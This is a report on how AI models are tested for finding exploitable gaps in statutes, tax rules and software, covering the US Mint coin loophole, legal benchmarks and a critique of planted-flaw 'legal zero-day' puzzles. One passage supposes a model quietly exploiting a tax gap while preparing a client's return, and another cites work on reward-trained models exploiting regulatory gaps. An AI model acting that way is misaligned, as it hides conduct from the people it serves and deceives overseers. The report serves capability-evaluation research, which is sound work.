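# Measuring how well AI models find exploitable gaps in legal, financial and security rules

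## What it means to find an exploitable gap in a rule system

A loophole is a place where a set of rules, as written, allows a result that the rule makers meant to prevent. Tax advisers look for loopholes for their clients and attackers look for them in software, while legislators and security teams look for them to close them. AI language models, which can read both legal text and program code, now do some of this searching, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it.

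One example of an exploitable gap is a loophole in a United States Mint program, closed in 2011. In June 2008 the Mint began selling one-dollar coins directly to the public, hoping to get more of them into use. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Mint blocks frequent fliers' scheme to collect easy miles*, buyers could pay by credit card, the Mint shipped the coins free, and one design, the Sacagawea dollar, had no purchase limit. Some frequent fliers bought coins by the thousand with cards that earned airline miles, deposited the coins at a bank and used the money to pay off the cards, so they earned the miles at no cost. In WYSO's *How Frequent Fliers Exploit a Government Program to Get Free Trips* (2011), a San Francisco science writer described trips around the world on miles she and her husband had earned this way.

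The Mint wrote to about 75 cardholders. Then, on 22 July 2011, it stopped accepting cards for the coins, as VendingMarketWatch reported in *U.S. Mint Ends Credit And Debit Card Purchases* (2011); buyers could still pay by check, money order or wire transfer. In its notice, which The Points Guy reprinted in *RIP Free Miles and Points Courtesy of the US Mint*, the Mint conceded that the practice was "not illegal" but called it "a clear abuse and misuse of the program".

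The Mint's terms of sale were a *rule system*, meaning any set of rules that settles what people may do or what earns them a reward. Statutes, tax codes, computer programs and games are also rule systems. The *gap* (used interchangeably with loophole) was the place where the terms let people collect miles without putting coins into circulation. The *exploit* was the course of action that used the gap to gain something, in this case buying coins with a card and depositing them at a bank. Card payment and free shipping are ordinary commercial terms, and they created a gap only in combination with the airlines' reward schemes, which the Mint did not control. The case is unusually clear because the Mint had stated its intention. A Mint notice of December 2009, which The E-Sylum carried in *Mint Publishes Rule Clarification Following WSJ's Article on Coin Scam*, gave the program's purpose as making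 the coins readily available to the public. Most rule systems come with no such statement, so people can argue about whether a surprising result is a gap at all.

### What a gap is not

Three other things look like an exploitable gap from a distance. A test that mixes them up with gaps will measure the wrong skill.

| | Do the rules as written permit the result? | Did their makers mean to prevent it? | Can someone bring it about for gain? |
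|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain violation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting error that nobody can use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest dispute over meaning | The parties disagree | The parties disagree | Only if their reading wins |

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, draws these lines every year when it estimates how much tax goes unpaid and splits the total by cause. It calls the total the "tax gap", meaning a shortfall of money rather than a loophole. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) attributes 14% of the 2023–24 shortfall to evasion, which violates the law. Avoidance, which HMRC describes as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law", accounts for 1%, or £0.7 billion. Another 12% falls under "legal interpretation", where neither side is necessarily trying to exploit the law. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure to come to terms with the tax gap* (2018) quotes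 HMRC's definition of this category, in which the taxpayer and the authority read the same law differently and arrive at different bills, for instance over how to classify an asset or divide profits within a group of companies.

The 1% figure leaves out Britain's most successful loopholes. TaxWatch (2019), a British research group, pointed out that HMRC excludes schemes that a defect in the law permits. If HMRC loses a case in court, later users of the same scheme drop out of the estimate. The line between avoidance and breaking the law is also disputed. TaxWatch (2021) counted avoidance as fraud, along with evasion, criminal attacks and the hidden economy, which brought its fraud total to £15.2 billion, or 43% of the shortfall at the time.

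*The Coming AI Hackers*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021), describes a drafting error that nobody could exploit. According to Schneier, a mistake in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody wanted this result, but no taxpayer could use the mistake to pay less, so in Schneier's terms it was a bug and not a vulnerability.

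Deliberate tax breaks are harder to classify. The same 2017 law contained special provisions for oil and gas partnerships and for large estates. Schneier observes that lobbyists constantly work to insert such provisions, sometimes without the sponsoring legislator understanding what they do. A break that the legislature meant to grant is not a gap, however unfair it may look. But if one lobbyist meant it and several hundred legislators never noticed it, whether it is a gap depends on whose intention counts. Schneier puts these cases in a separate class because they target the process that makes the law rather than the law itself.

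### Schneier's argument that any rule system can be hacked

Discussions of this subject usually start with Schneier's 2021 essay, but the idea is older. *Human Indignity* (2018) described a hypothetical superintelligent AI finding "zero-day law exploits", after the security term for a flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it. Schneier argued that a tax code is an algorithm, even if no computer runs it, because it takes a year's financial information as input and returns an amount owed. Like any long and complicated code, it contains mistakes, and people can trigger some of them on purpose for gain. Such mistakes are called vulnerabilities in software and loopholes in tax, where the exploits are called avoidance strategies.

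Thousands of tax attorneys and accountants read the tax code line by line, looking for something to exploit. Schneier calls them "black-hat researchers", borrowing the security term for people who look for flaws to exploit rather than report. The American tax statute is about 2,600 pages long, or some 70,000 with regulations and rulings included. Much of the difficulty lies in how the parts interact. Schneier's main example is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a structure that American multinationals used into the 2010s and that depended on the tax laws of several countries at once.

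Schneier then asks what happens when an AI system does the searching. Human hackers have limited time and expertise, and they worry about reputation and punishment. An AI system given the world's tax codes would have none of these limits, and it might find hundreds of loopholes when legislatures need years to close one. His book *A Hacker's Mind*, published in February 2023, extends the argument to sport, finance and politics. He announced it in *New Book*, where he defined a hack as something that a system permits but that is "unanticipated and unwanted by its designers".

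A reader objected under that announcement that a loophole which survives an audit or a trial is part of the rules, and that the accountant who found it understood them better than the officials did. Schneier agreed, and replied that hackers likewise understand code better than its developers do. His reply is fair about skill, but it overlooks that a judge can decline to read a statute as written, while a computer executes a program as written. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the researchers behind a recent set of findings in German law, who accept this point: "Courts absorb most exploits through interpretation". Calling something a gap in a statute is therefore partly a prediction about what a court would do with it.

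In his 2021 essay, Schneier wrote that before an AI could hack a system, someone had to formalize the rules so that a computer could process them, give the AI a goal, and supply feedback on its performance. Games meet these conditions easily and financial markets come close. Most law does not, and he concluded that ambiguity would protect it for some time. He also held that loosely worded systems contain more loopholes, which helps human advisers, but he expected the vagueness to hinder an AI. The first condition now matters much less, because language models can process statutes written in ordinary prose, as they did for the German researchers. Feedback is still scarce, since courts will not rule quickly on large numbers of trial schemes.

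### Spotting, checking and carrying out

"Finding a loophole" covers three different jobs, and a model may be good at one and poor at the next.

*Spotting* a candidate gap means noticing that the rules might permit something their makers did not want. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), drawing on earlier psychological work, lists four things an agent must do to exploit a loophole in an instruction: represent its own goals, infer the other party's goals, recognize that the two conflict, and recognize that the wording is ambiguous. Spotting a gap already requires all four, and two of them depend on understanding what other people want, which an agent cannot learn from close reading alone.

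*Checking* means establishing that the plan would still work given the other rules and the decisions of whoever applies them. The coin buyers had to know that the card company would treat coins as an ordinary purchase and that the bank would take them back. A commenter on Schneier's book announcement described a candidate that fails at this stage. He had compared a statute defining school election districts with the official map and found that one boundary stopped a block or so short. The board of elections had filled in the missing stretch, as American law allows an agency to do, so there was nothing to exploit. He expected AI to produce so many false positives like this that people would stop using it to look for gaps. Whether he was right depends on how well models check, which a score for spotting alone does not measure.

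*Carrying out* an exploit means taking the steps it requires, such as placing orders, setting up companies, filing returns or running code. This can be most of the work. In the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, which Schneier recounts, a flaw in a widely used software package got the attackers only into a web portal for complaints. They still had to find credentials, move through the network and spend four months downloading the records of 147 million people.

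### Measuring a skill that could do harm

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Developers and government institutes run these tests to learn of such an ability before someone misuses it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends capability evaluations as one way to manage risk, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that these tests cannot yet rule out that a model has a particular harmful capability.

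Finding gaps is a *dual-use* capability because it helps both those who attack a system and those who repair it. A software company can search its own code before release, and Schneier suggests that anyone could search a bill the same way before the vote, so that its loopholes become part of the debate. He expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but worries about the years before that, when people can search old rules that nobody tested. How bad those years are depends on how fast the owners of the rules can act. The Mint closed its gap with one notice. In December 2017 the American tax authority took only days to rule against most attempts to prepay the next year's property tax before a new cap took effect. But according to Schneier, the error about military death benefits was still in the law almost four years later, even though everyone acknowledged it. A reader of his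 shorter piece, *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), doubted that defenders would gain the advantage even in software, arguing that companies barely check their products before release now and that a better tool gives them no new reason to.

*Ability* is what a model can do when it tries, and *willingness* is what it tends to do unasked. Suppose two models read the same tax statute and, when told to look for gaps, both find the same one. A client then asks each model to prepare an ordinary return. One uses the gap without mentioning it, and the other files a plain return. The models have equal ability but differ in willingness. Schneier similarly distinguishes an AI that someone instructs to hack a system from one that does so inadvertently while pursuing another goal. He thinks the second is more dangerous because nobody may notice. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) examines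 whether this second danger arises when models are trained to maximize a reward and exploiting regulatory gaps increases it.

A model's ability and how safely it behaves need to be measured separately. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability, as rated by public votes on the LMArena leaderboard, with how safely they behaved when they had a chance to misuse a dangerous capability. The correlation was about 0.10, so general ability barely predicted safe behavior. *FUSE* (2026) explains that measuring only knowledge overstates the risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and refuse to share them. It also explains that counting only refusals understates the risk, since a model that turns down most requests may give usable answers to the few it accepts.

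A model can also score low on a test of ability because it is unwilling to do the task. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Without it, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but didn't show it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) builds this distinction between having a competence and displaying it into its account of testing.

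### Why evaluators test software and mostly leave law alone

Hackers have played "capture the flag", attacking rival teams' computers while defending their own, since the mid-1990s. In 2016 DARPA, the American defense research agency, held a version for machines. Seven finalists had ten hours to find flaws in custom software that no one had analyzed before, exploit them against the other entrants and patch their own copies. The event therefore tested spotting, checking, exploiting and repairing flaws, and computers could score it because an exploit against a program either works or fails. The winning system, Mayhem, then entered a capture-the-flag contest against human teams and came last.

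*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) notes that legal frameworks have no automated testing and often span overlapping jurisdictions that nobody maintains consistently. To find out whether a legal exploit works, an evaluator must ask lawyers, who may disagree, or wait for a court to rule. According to the paper, existing evaluations mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, mass misinformation, faster AI development and autonomous power-seeking. Sadler and Sherburn worry that a settled list creates blind spots, and they propose adding the "legal zero-day", an undiscovered flaw in law that would disrupt government or society as soon as someone used it. Few loopholes are nearly that serious, and the coin scheme was not. Ordinary gaps tend to cause lost revenue or weakened rules spread over many cases, and tests designed around catastrophe are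 poorly suited to measuring that kind of harm.

The record is long for software but short and scattered for statutes, tax and financial regulation. Three questions need answers: how well AI models can spot, check and carry out exploits across these rule systems; what a measurement would have to include before anyone should trust a low score; and whether developers and regulators should track this skill as they already track the ability to attack computers.

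## Tests of ordinary legal reasoning

Most published tests of AI models on law measure whether a model applies rules correctly, not whether it finds gaps in them. These tests cover dozens of models, and the main ones have results from October and November 2026. Tests of gap-finding are much scarcer, and how well ordinary legal tests can substitute for them depends on how much the two tasks have in common.

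Suppose a town library lets readers keep a book for 21 days and charges them 50 cents for each extra day. It adopted these two rules so that popular books would circulate. An examiner might ask what Ana owes if she kept a novel for 26 days. The answer is $2.50, and anyone who knows the rules can grade it.

A different question is what a reader could do under these rules that the library wanted to prevent. The solver is given no facts and has to infer what the library wanted, then think of a situation in which the rules fail to achieve it. One answer is to return the novel on day 21, borrow it again at once, and keep doing so all year without paying anything. Another solver might find a different answer. Either might fail in practice because the librarian refuses or some third rule puts waiting readers first.

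An examiner could turn this gap into an ordinary question by stating that Ben returned the novel on day 21 and borrowed it again a minute later, then asking whether he owes a fine. A model would get full marks for answering no, even if it did not recognize that Ben had defeated the rule's purpose. Checking a gap involves applying rules, but a model can apply rules well without ever finding a gap.

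### From short questions to whole assignments

LegalBench, released in 2023, is a large collection of short legal tasks, many of which ask the model to pick a category. The model may have to recall a rule, predict an outcome, interpret a clause or say what function an argument serves. In the issue-spotting tasks, the model only decides whether a given fact matters under a given law, which is different from finding a gap in that law. The test no longer separates strong models well. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a table that the testing company updated on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 88.56%. The next eleven models are within two points of it, and GPT-4 Turbo, which is more than two years older, gets 80.46%.

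*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what lawyers do. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 open questions on American law, spending about four hours per question. The model gets search tools and up to three hours. Each question has a rubric listing about nine things a correct answer must contain, and an answer counts only if it meets every item and its citations hold up. In one sample question, a haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company wants to know whether it can stop paying. This is much harder than the question about Ana's library fine, but it is the same kind of question because both supply the facts.

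Of the 13 models in the paper, all released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 42.9%. By 5 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%. Three models tied for second at 55.29%, one question behind on the 208-question test set.

Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell to 8.7%, so most of its score came from looking up the law rather than remembering it. Drozdov and colleagues also found that models got 20.4% of questions fully right when they had to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the other questions. Models may have the same weakness when looking for gaps, since many gaps come from the way rules interact, as in the coin scheme and the Double Irish.

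Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks modeled on the work a partner gives an associate. The model gets a short instruction and a folder of documents, and must deliver a finished piece of work. In one task, a client wants to buy a fictional software company for $458 million, and the model has to report on contracts whose terms change when the company gets a new owner. The folder contains nine planted legal issues, and 57 criteria test whether the report deals with them.

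Of the three benchmarks, this one comes closest to gap-finding, because the model has to notice problems scattered over many documents. But the model is told which type of clause to look for, and a planted issue need not be a gap. For example, one license in the folder stops being exclusive after a takeover. The licensor presumably intended that, and the buyer's lawyer only has to notice it.

In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published on 26 May, the best model completed 7.1% of the tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks first with 27.08%. Some of the increase may come from repairs to the test, since Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met and Vals AI fixed parts of the software. A separate run, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, gives no credit for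 work that contains a serious invented or false statement. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 has the top score in that run, 20.8%. Vals AI warns that its own figures are not comparable with those from that run.

These scores look low partly because of the grading. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27% of the tasks, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If a model met each criterion with a probability of 0.963, independently of the others, it would complete about 10% of such tasks (0.963^60). The actual 27% is higher, which suggests that mistakes cluster in certain tasks.

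Some models appear in all three of Vals AI's tables. Five of them are listed here.

| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench | Legal Agent Benchmark (Vals AI's run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3% | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.4% | 47.1% | 18.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2% | 46.2% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.0% | 38.9% | 12.1% |
| Inkling | 83.0% | 28.4% | 3.8% |

These models' scores span about five points on LegalBench and more than twenty on each of the other two tests. The three tests rank the models in roughly the same order, with some large exceptions. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Mistral Large 4 Preview by 24 points on Legal Research Bench, but both complete 17.5% of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark. Since scores on one legal test only loosely predict scores on another, they probably don't precisely predict how well a model finds exploitable gaps either.

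### What critics say about the tests

Finck (2026), in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, argues that no existing benchmark can show whether a model performs doctrinal reasoning, the interpretive work at the core of law. She argues that most benchmarks test the supporting tasks of a paralegal. Taken literally, her claim is probably too strong, because Drozdov and colleagues label 262 of their questions as doctrinal, meaning that they involve finding the controlling legal test and applying precedent to the facts.

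*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law, is a better counterexample. It tested 12 models on exam cases that require a written solution in four steps: name the rule to examine, define its elements, match the facts to each element, and conclude. On 15 newly written cases, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69.3 points out of 100. The human participants, mostly law students with two hours per case, averaged 50.0 without AI and 65.7 with it. But each of these cases comes with a reference solution, and Finck's complaint has more force for questions on which lawyers cannot agree on one.

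Lawyers often disagree about how to grade exam answers. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked 15 scripts from a German beginners' exam. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on a scale of 0 to 18, and only 42% of grades fell within one point of the script's average. In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) notes that these graders had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. He also describes a 1968 study of 17 American law professors. One professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, but the average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96.

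Detailed rubrics are a sensible response to this, and they seem to work for ordinary questions. Legal Research Bench uses a *model judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of rubric items, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time.

A rubric's author has to decide in advance what counts as right, which is a problem when other answers are defensible. German examination law forbids graders to mark a defensible solution wrong just because it departs from the expected one, and Nagl found no automatic grader that had been tested on such solutions. In BenGER, the judge and the human graders differed most over presentation and over results reached by a different route from the reference solution. LegalBench has the same problem on a small scale. One of its questions asks where the American rules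 of civil procedure describe notice requirements. Both Rule 4 and Rule 5 deal with notice, but Vals AI marks an answer that leads with Rule 5 as incorrect. A rubric's author may well not have foreseen a newly discovered gap, so a judge following the rubric could easily mark it wrong.

Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue in *There is no free benchmark* (July 2026) that every group that might build these tests has a drawback. Vendors have the money and expertise, but they gain from choosing tasks that make their products look good. Law firms know the work, but they compete with each other and have reason to keep their results private. Academics are more independent but short of funds, and they usually have to publish their questions, which can then end up in a model's training data. Governments have a public mandate but little technical capacity. Guha and colleagues describe a case in which an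 academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool made things up on 33% of queries. The company replied that its internal testing showed an error rate of 10%, and outsiders could not tell which test was closer to real use.

Harvey is a vendor in this sense. It lets outside firms run its private tasks, which helps prevent inflated scores, but it could still choose tasks that make it look good. Guha and colleagues also complain that no public benchmark covers legal research questions. Legal Research Bench has since partly filled that gap, although Vals AI has released only five of its questions.

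The incentives look worse for gap-finding. A tax practice that discovers a model is good at finding loopholes has an obvious reason to keep quiet, and a vendor might not want to advertise the skill either. If so, published legal benchmarks will tend to omit it even where somebody has measured it privately.

### Legal scores as evidence about gap-finding

A high score on Legal Research Bench is decent evidence that a model can find the relevant law, read it and say what it permits in a given situation. Checking a proposed exploit requires this ability, so a model that has it should be better at rejecting ideas that fail, such as the supposed hole in the school district map.

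These tests are much weaker evidence about spotting gaps. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks use questions lawyers have already prepared by selecting and ordering the relevant facts. They regard benchmark scores as an upper bound on how well models would help people without lawyers. The preparation matters at least as much for finding gaps, because someone looking for a gap starts without any question. Drozdov and colleagues also kept only questions whose answers were objective enough for attorneys to agree on. They acknowledge that this leaves out strategy and judgment under uncertainty, which make up a good deal of work on loopholes.

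Low scores on these tests can understate a model's ability to find exploitable gaps. All-pass grading suits client work, where one missed risk can ruin a deal. But a person hunting for gaps can try hundreds of ideas and need only one to work. A model that completes 27% of its assignments while meeting 96% of the criteria may be good enough for this. A model can also lose points for reasons unrelated to ability. When Vals AI ran the question about the refrigerated trailers, the provider's content filter blocked Claude Sonnet 5's answer.

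Giving the same models tests of both ordinary legal reasoning and gap-finding, then correlating the results, would settle the matter directly. Neither Vals AI nor Harvey publishes such a comparison with its scores. Piecing one together from separate studies would be risky because evaluations of legal AI measure different tasks and capture particular tools at one moment, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes. The gap-finding tests could include puzzles with flaws planted in statutes and tests of tax strategies. LegalBench would be a poor choice for testing ordinary legal reasoning because recent models' scores on it are so close together.

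Legal scores and gap-finding scores could be strongly correlated without one skill depending on the other, because newer and larger models tend to improve at most things at once. A better test would compare models of similar general ability that differ in legal skill. If the models with more legal skill also found more gaps, ordinary legal benchmarks would be a useful early warning of gap-finding ability.

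## Flaws in statutes and regulations: planted puzzles and findings in German law

Two pairs of researchers have tested whether models can find flaws in the law. Sadler and Sherburn, who proposed the idea of the legal zero-day, had lawyers hide flaws in real statutes and asked models to find them. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used models to search German regulations and reported flaws that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. Sadler and Sherburn knew which flaws the models should find, but those flaws were artificial. Ringe and Folkerts searched real regulations as written, so they had no list of known flaws to check the models' findings against.

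### The Australian citizenship crisis as a test of the definition

Sadler and Sherburn count a flaw as a legal zero-day only if it meets five criteria:

1. It is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
2. It takes effect at once, without litigation, a long legal process or an official's decision.
3. It comes from outside the legal system, which rules out disruptive new statutes and executive actions.
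4. It seriously impairs government, regulation or some other function of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to fix, and officials cannot simply waive it away.

These criteria exclude laws that have lapsed through disuse, laws that lag behind technology, and ordinary changes in how courts interpret old laws.

The main example comes from Australia, where section 44(i) of the constitution bars citizens of a foreign power from parliament. In June 2017 a barrister in Perth asked the New Zealand authorities to search their register of citizens, and learned that Scott Ludlam, a senator born in New Zealand, had never given up his New Zealand citizenship. Ludlam resigned on 14 July. Over the following year another fourteen members of parliament resigned or were disqualified by the High Court, including the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce.

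Sadler and Sherburn hold that the crisis meets all five criteria. It came from outside the legal system, since a private lawyer's question to a foreign registry set it off. Its novelty is much more doubtful, because the High Court had ruled two candidates ineligible under the same clause in 1992. Twomey (2018), in *Section 44 of the Constitution*, observes that the Court's main 2017 judgment stuck closely to that precedent. An opinion article, UNSW's *Constitutional inertia has parliament stuck in the status quo* (2018), lists inquiries in 1981, 1988 and 1997 that each called for section 44 to be repealed or rewritten. The 1997 committee thought the section might disqualify 30 or more members.

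The discovery in 2017 was mostly about which members held a second citizenship. The Court also settled one legal question when it rejected the government's argument that members who did not know about their foreign citizenship should keep their seats.

The flaw only partly meets the second criterion, immediate effect. Section 44 disqualified the members from the day of their nomination, but much of the effect depended on later court rulings. Twomey explains that a member of the lower house could resign, because resignation and disqualification both led to a by-election. For a senator, resignation creates an ordinary vacancy while disqualification leads to a recount, so a court had to decide which applied. Joyce lost his seat through the High Court's judgment of 27 October, more than three months after Ludlam left, although Sadler and Sherburn write that the flaw forced him to resign.

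The disruption was serious, though probably less so than Sadler and Sherburn suggest when they describe normal government as paralyzed for about 18 months. The crisis lasted a little over a year, and the government briefly lost its majority in the lower house. But six of the seven lower-house members won their seats back, and the seventh seat stayed with the same party.

Australia meets the last criterion. A parliamentary committee recommended a referendum on section 44 in May 2018 (New South Wales Bar Association, *Excluded*, 2018), and the government took six years to publish its response (Australian Government, 2024).

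So the crisis fits the definition loosely, and it is an odd basis for a test of loophole-finding. The High Court accepted that section 44(i) exists to keep people with split allegiance out of parliament. Nobody got around that rule, but it applied to more people than anyone had realised. The decisive step was searching a citizenship register, which a model that can only read statutes could not have done.

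Sadler and Sherburn mention other cases, such as New Zealand's discovery in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, and several mass releases of prisoners after legal errors. From these they infer "a vast landscape of undiscovered vulnerabilities". A few examples cannot establish how many more flaws there are, but they show that people find such flaws fairly often without searching systematically.

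### How lawyers built the puzzles

The puzzles test a narrower skill than the Australian case suggests. Sadler and Sherburn asked volunteer lawyers to introduce hard-to-spot flaws into existing laws to test whether a model can trace complex legal logic through several statutes.

Each lawyer chose a legal framework in his or her own field and picked out technically complex provisions that the framework needs to work. The lawyer then looked in these provisions for "load-bearing" clauses, where a small change has large consequences, and altered the text so that the change seemed to serve a sensible purpose but stopped the law from working. Each puzzle took 3 to 10 hours. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) reports nine puzzles, drawn from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil, so the whole set took 27 to 90 hours of lawyers' time. The subjects include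 food safety, telecommunications, copyright and citizenship.

Sadler and Sherburn describe one puzzle in general terms. A lawyer slightly changed the definitions in a piece of technical legislation. The new definitions still matched the plain English meaning of the words, and would look unremarkable even to lawyers somewhat familiar with the scheme. But the duties and safeguards later in the act depended on those definitions and now covered much less, so conduct that most people would expect to be illegal was no longer illegal.

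Suppose the rules of the town library from the previous section are now ten pages long, and an amendment on the first page defines a "reader" as a person with a current library card. The rule on page nine charges fines to "readers", so anyone whose card expires while a book is overdue owes nothing from then on. The amendment looks harmless by itself, so a solver can find the flaw only by checking whether each rule that uses the word still works as intended under the new definition.

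The models received both the original legislation and the altered act. They were told to act as strategic reviewers for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's federal laws. They had to find critical failures, gaps or loopholes before the law took effect, ignore typographical errors, and explain why each problem mattered. The task is defensive, but a correct answer would be just as useful to someone who wanted to exploit the flaw.

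Several features of this setup make the puzzles easier than finding a flaw in the statute book. The models were told to look for serious problems and were given both versions, so they could in principle compare the texts and examine each difference. The lawyers had also cut long acts down to the sections needed for the solution, because the full documents would not fit into the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once). Sadler and Sherburn acknowledge that these cuts remove much of the complexity of a real search.

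Each puzzle has a single accepted answer, so a model that noticed a real flaw in the original statute would get no credit for it. The models also had no tools or internet search, which made the test harder. Sadler and Sherburn ruled out search because a model could use it to look up the real law and see what had changed. A model may still remember the real act from its training data. They suggest that a future version could use an entirely new bill with flaws written into it, which would allow search but take lawyers far more time.

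### The model judge

A *model judge*, OpenAI's o3, compared each answer with the lawyer's explanation of the planted flaw. To check the judge, expert lawyers graded 25 answers by hand, and o3's grades matched theirs on all 25. Sadler and Sherburn conclude that this gives confidence in the automated scores.

The judge graded all 25 checked answers correctly, which is some evidence that it is reliable, but 25 answers are too few when scores are this low. A judge that made mistakes on 11% of answers would still have about a 5% chance of getting 25 in a row right, so the check cannot rule out an error rate of several percent. The lowest-scoring model solved under 2% of its attempts. If the judge wrongly accepted one failed answer in fifty, that could account for the model's entire score.

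According to Diakopoulos, the researchers used the lawyers' grades to develop a grading prompt that matched them. If they tuned the prompt on the same 25 answers they later used to validate it, the perfect agreement is much weaker evidence that the judge is accurate. The judge was also one of the six models under test, so it graded its own answers. This should be less of a concern here than in essay grading, because the judge was given the correct explanation, which makes grading fairly mechanical.

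Self-grading is a bigger problem when a judge has to form its own view of what a good answer is.

The scores measure *recall*, the share of known flaws that a model found. Sadler and Sherburn do not report *precision*, the share of a model's reported flaws that were real. A model that listed the planted flaw among twenty imaginary ones might score as well as one that reported only the planted flaw, although a lawyer would much prefer the second answer.

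### What the scores can support

Sadler and Sherburn tested a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all versions from April and May 2025. Each model attempted each of the nine puzzles 10 or 30 times, for a total of 90 or 270 attempts per model. The published percentages convert exactly into whole numbers of solved attempts.

| Model | Runs per puzzle | Score with 95% interval | Solved attempts |
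|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10.00% ± 13.50 | 9 of 90 |
| o3 | 10 | 6.67% ± 9.70 | 6 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 5.19% ± 5.26 | 14 of 270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 3.33% ± 3.50 | 9 of 270 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 2.22% ± 3.35 | 2 of 90 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 1.85% ± 2.78 | 5 of 270 |

The best model's interval is wide because its 90 attempts included repeated attempts at the same puzzles. A model that solves a puzzle once will often solve it again, so ten attempts at one puzzle provide less evidence of general skill than single attempts at ten different puzzles. If all 90 attempts had been independent, the margin would have been about 6 points instead of 13.5.

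Diakopoulos reports that no model ever solved four of the nine puzzles and that success rates on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. The six models' average score is 4.9%, so the success rates on the nine puzzles should add up to about 44 percentage points if every model counts equally. The puzzle with the 30% rate would account for about two-thirds of that total. The published ranking may therefore mostly reflect how well each model did on that one puzzle.

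The results do not support Sadler and Sherburn's claim that their test differentiates between models, because all six intervals overlap and extend to zero. Overlap does not prove that two models are equal. Every model attempted the same puzzles, so a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison might reveal a difference that the separate intervals hide, but Sadler and Sherburn do not report such a comparison. Claude Opus 4, the larger of Anthropic's two models, scored below Claude Sonnet 4, as would sometimes happen if the differences were mostly noise.

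They also argue from the narrow spread of scores that finding such flaws was still beyond all the models, rather than an ability that improves gradually from one model to the next. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the test tells models apart. It also sounds like a floor effect, where a test is so hard that weak and middling performers all score near zero, although Sadler and Sherburn say their test avoids this.

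More runs would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few puzzles. If new puzzles varied as much as the old ones, about 66 of them would bring the best model's margin of error down to 5 points. At 3 to 10 hours each, they would take roughly 200 to 660 hours of expert work.

The claim that models fall well below human experts has even less support, because the study reports no human scores. The lawyers who wrote the puzzles knew the answers, so their success would prove nothing. Other lawyers might also do badly, since Sadler and Sherburn say the altered definitions in their example would not seem odd to a lawyer with some knowledge of the scheme. In the German exam benchmark in the previous section, people sat the same cases as the models, and the best model beat them. A similar comparison here would need lawyers from the right field who had never seen the puzzle,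 working from the same abridged texts under a time limit.

These results are also old. The journal version appeared in 2026, but nobody seems to have rerun the test on newer models. Models have become much better at ordinary legal work since the test. On Legal Research Bench, for example, the top score rose by about 13 points within 2026 alone. A score of 10% from the spring of 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what models can do in December 2026. Repeating the test would be cheap, since Sadler and Sherburn list a total cost of $193 for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and nothing for Google's.

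Diakopoulos assumes that any model would do much better with tools and search, because it could read legal commentary online. This is plausible for flaws in real law but less clear for planted flaws, because nobody has written commentary on a change that a volunteer lawyer invented. Background reading on the original scheme could still help. The average score also understates what a user could get from repeated attempts, provided that the user could recognize the right answer.

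The study shows that models from early 2025, reading without any tools, sometimes traced a planted flaw through a statute and explained why it mattered, but they usually failed.

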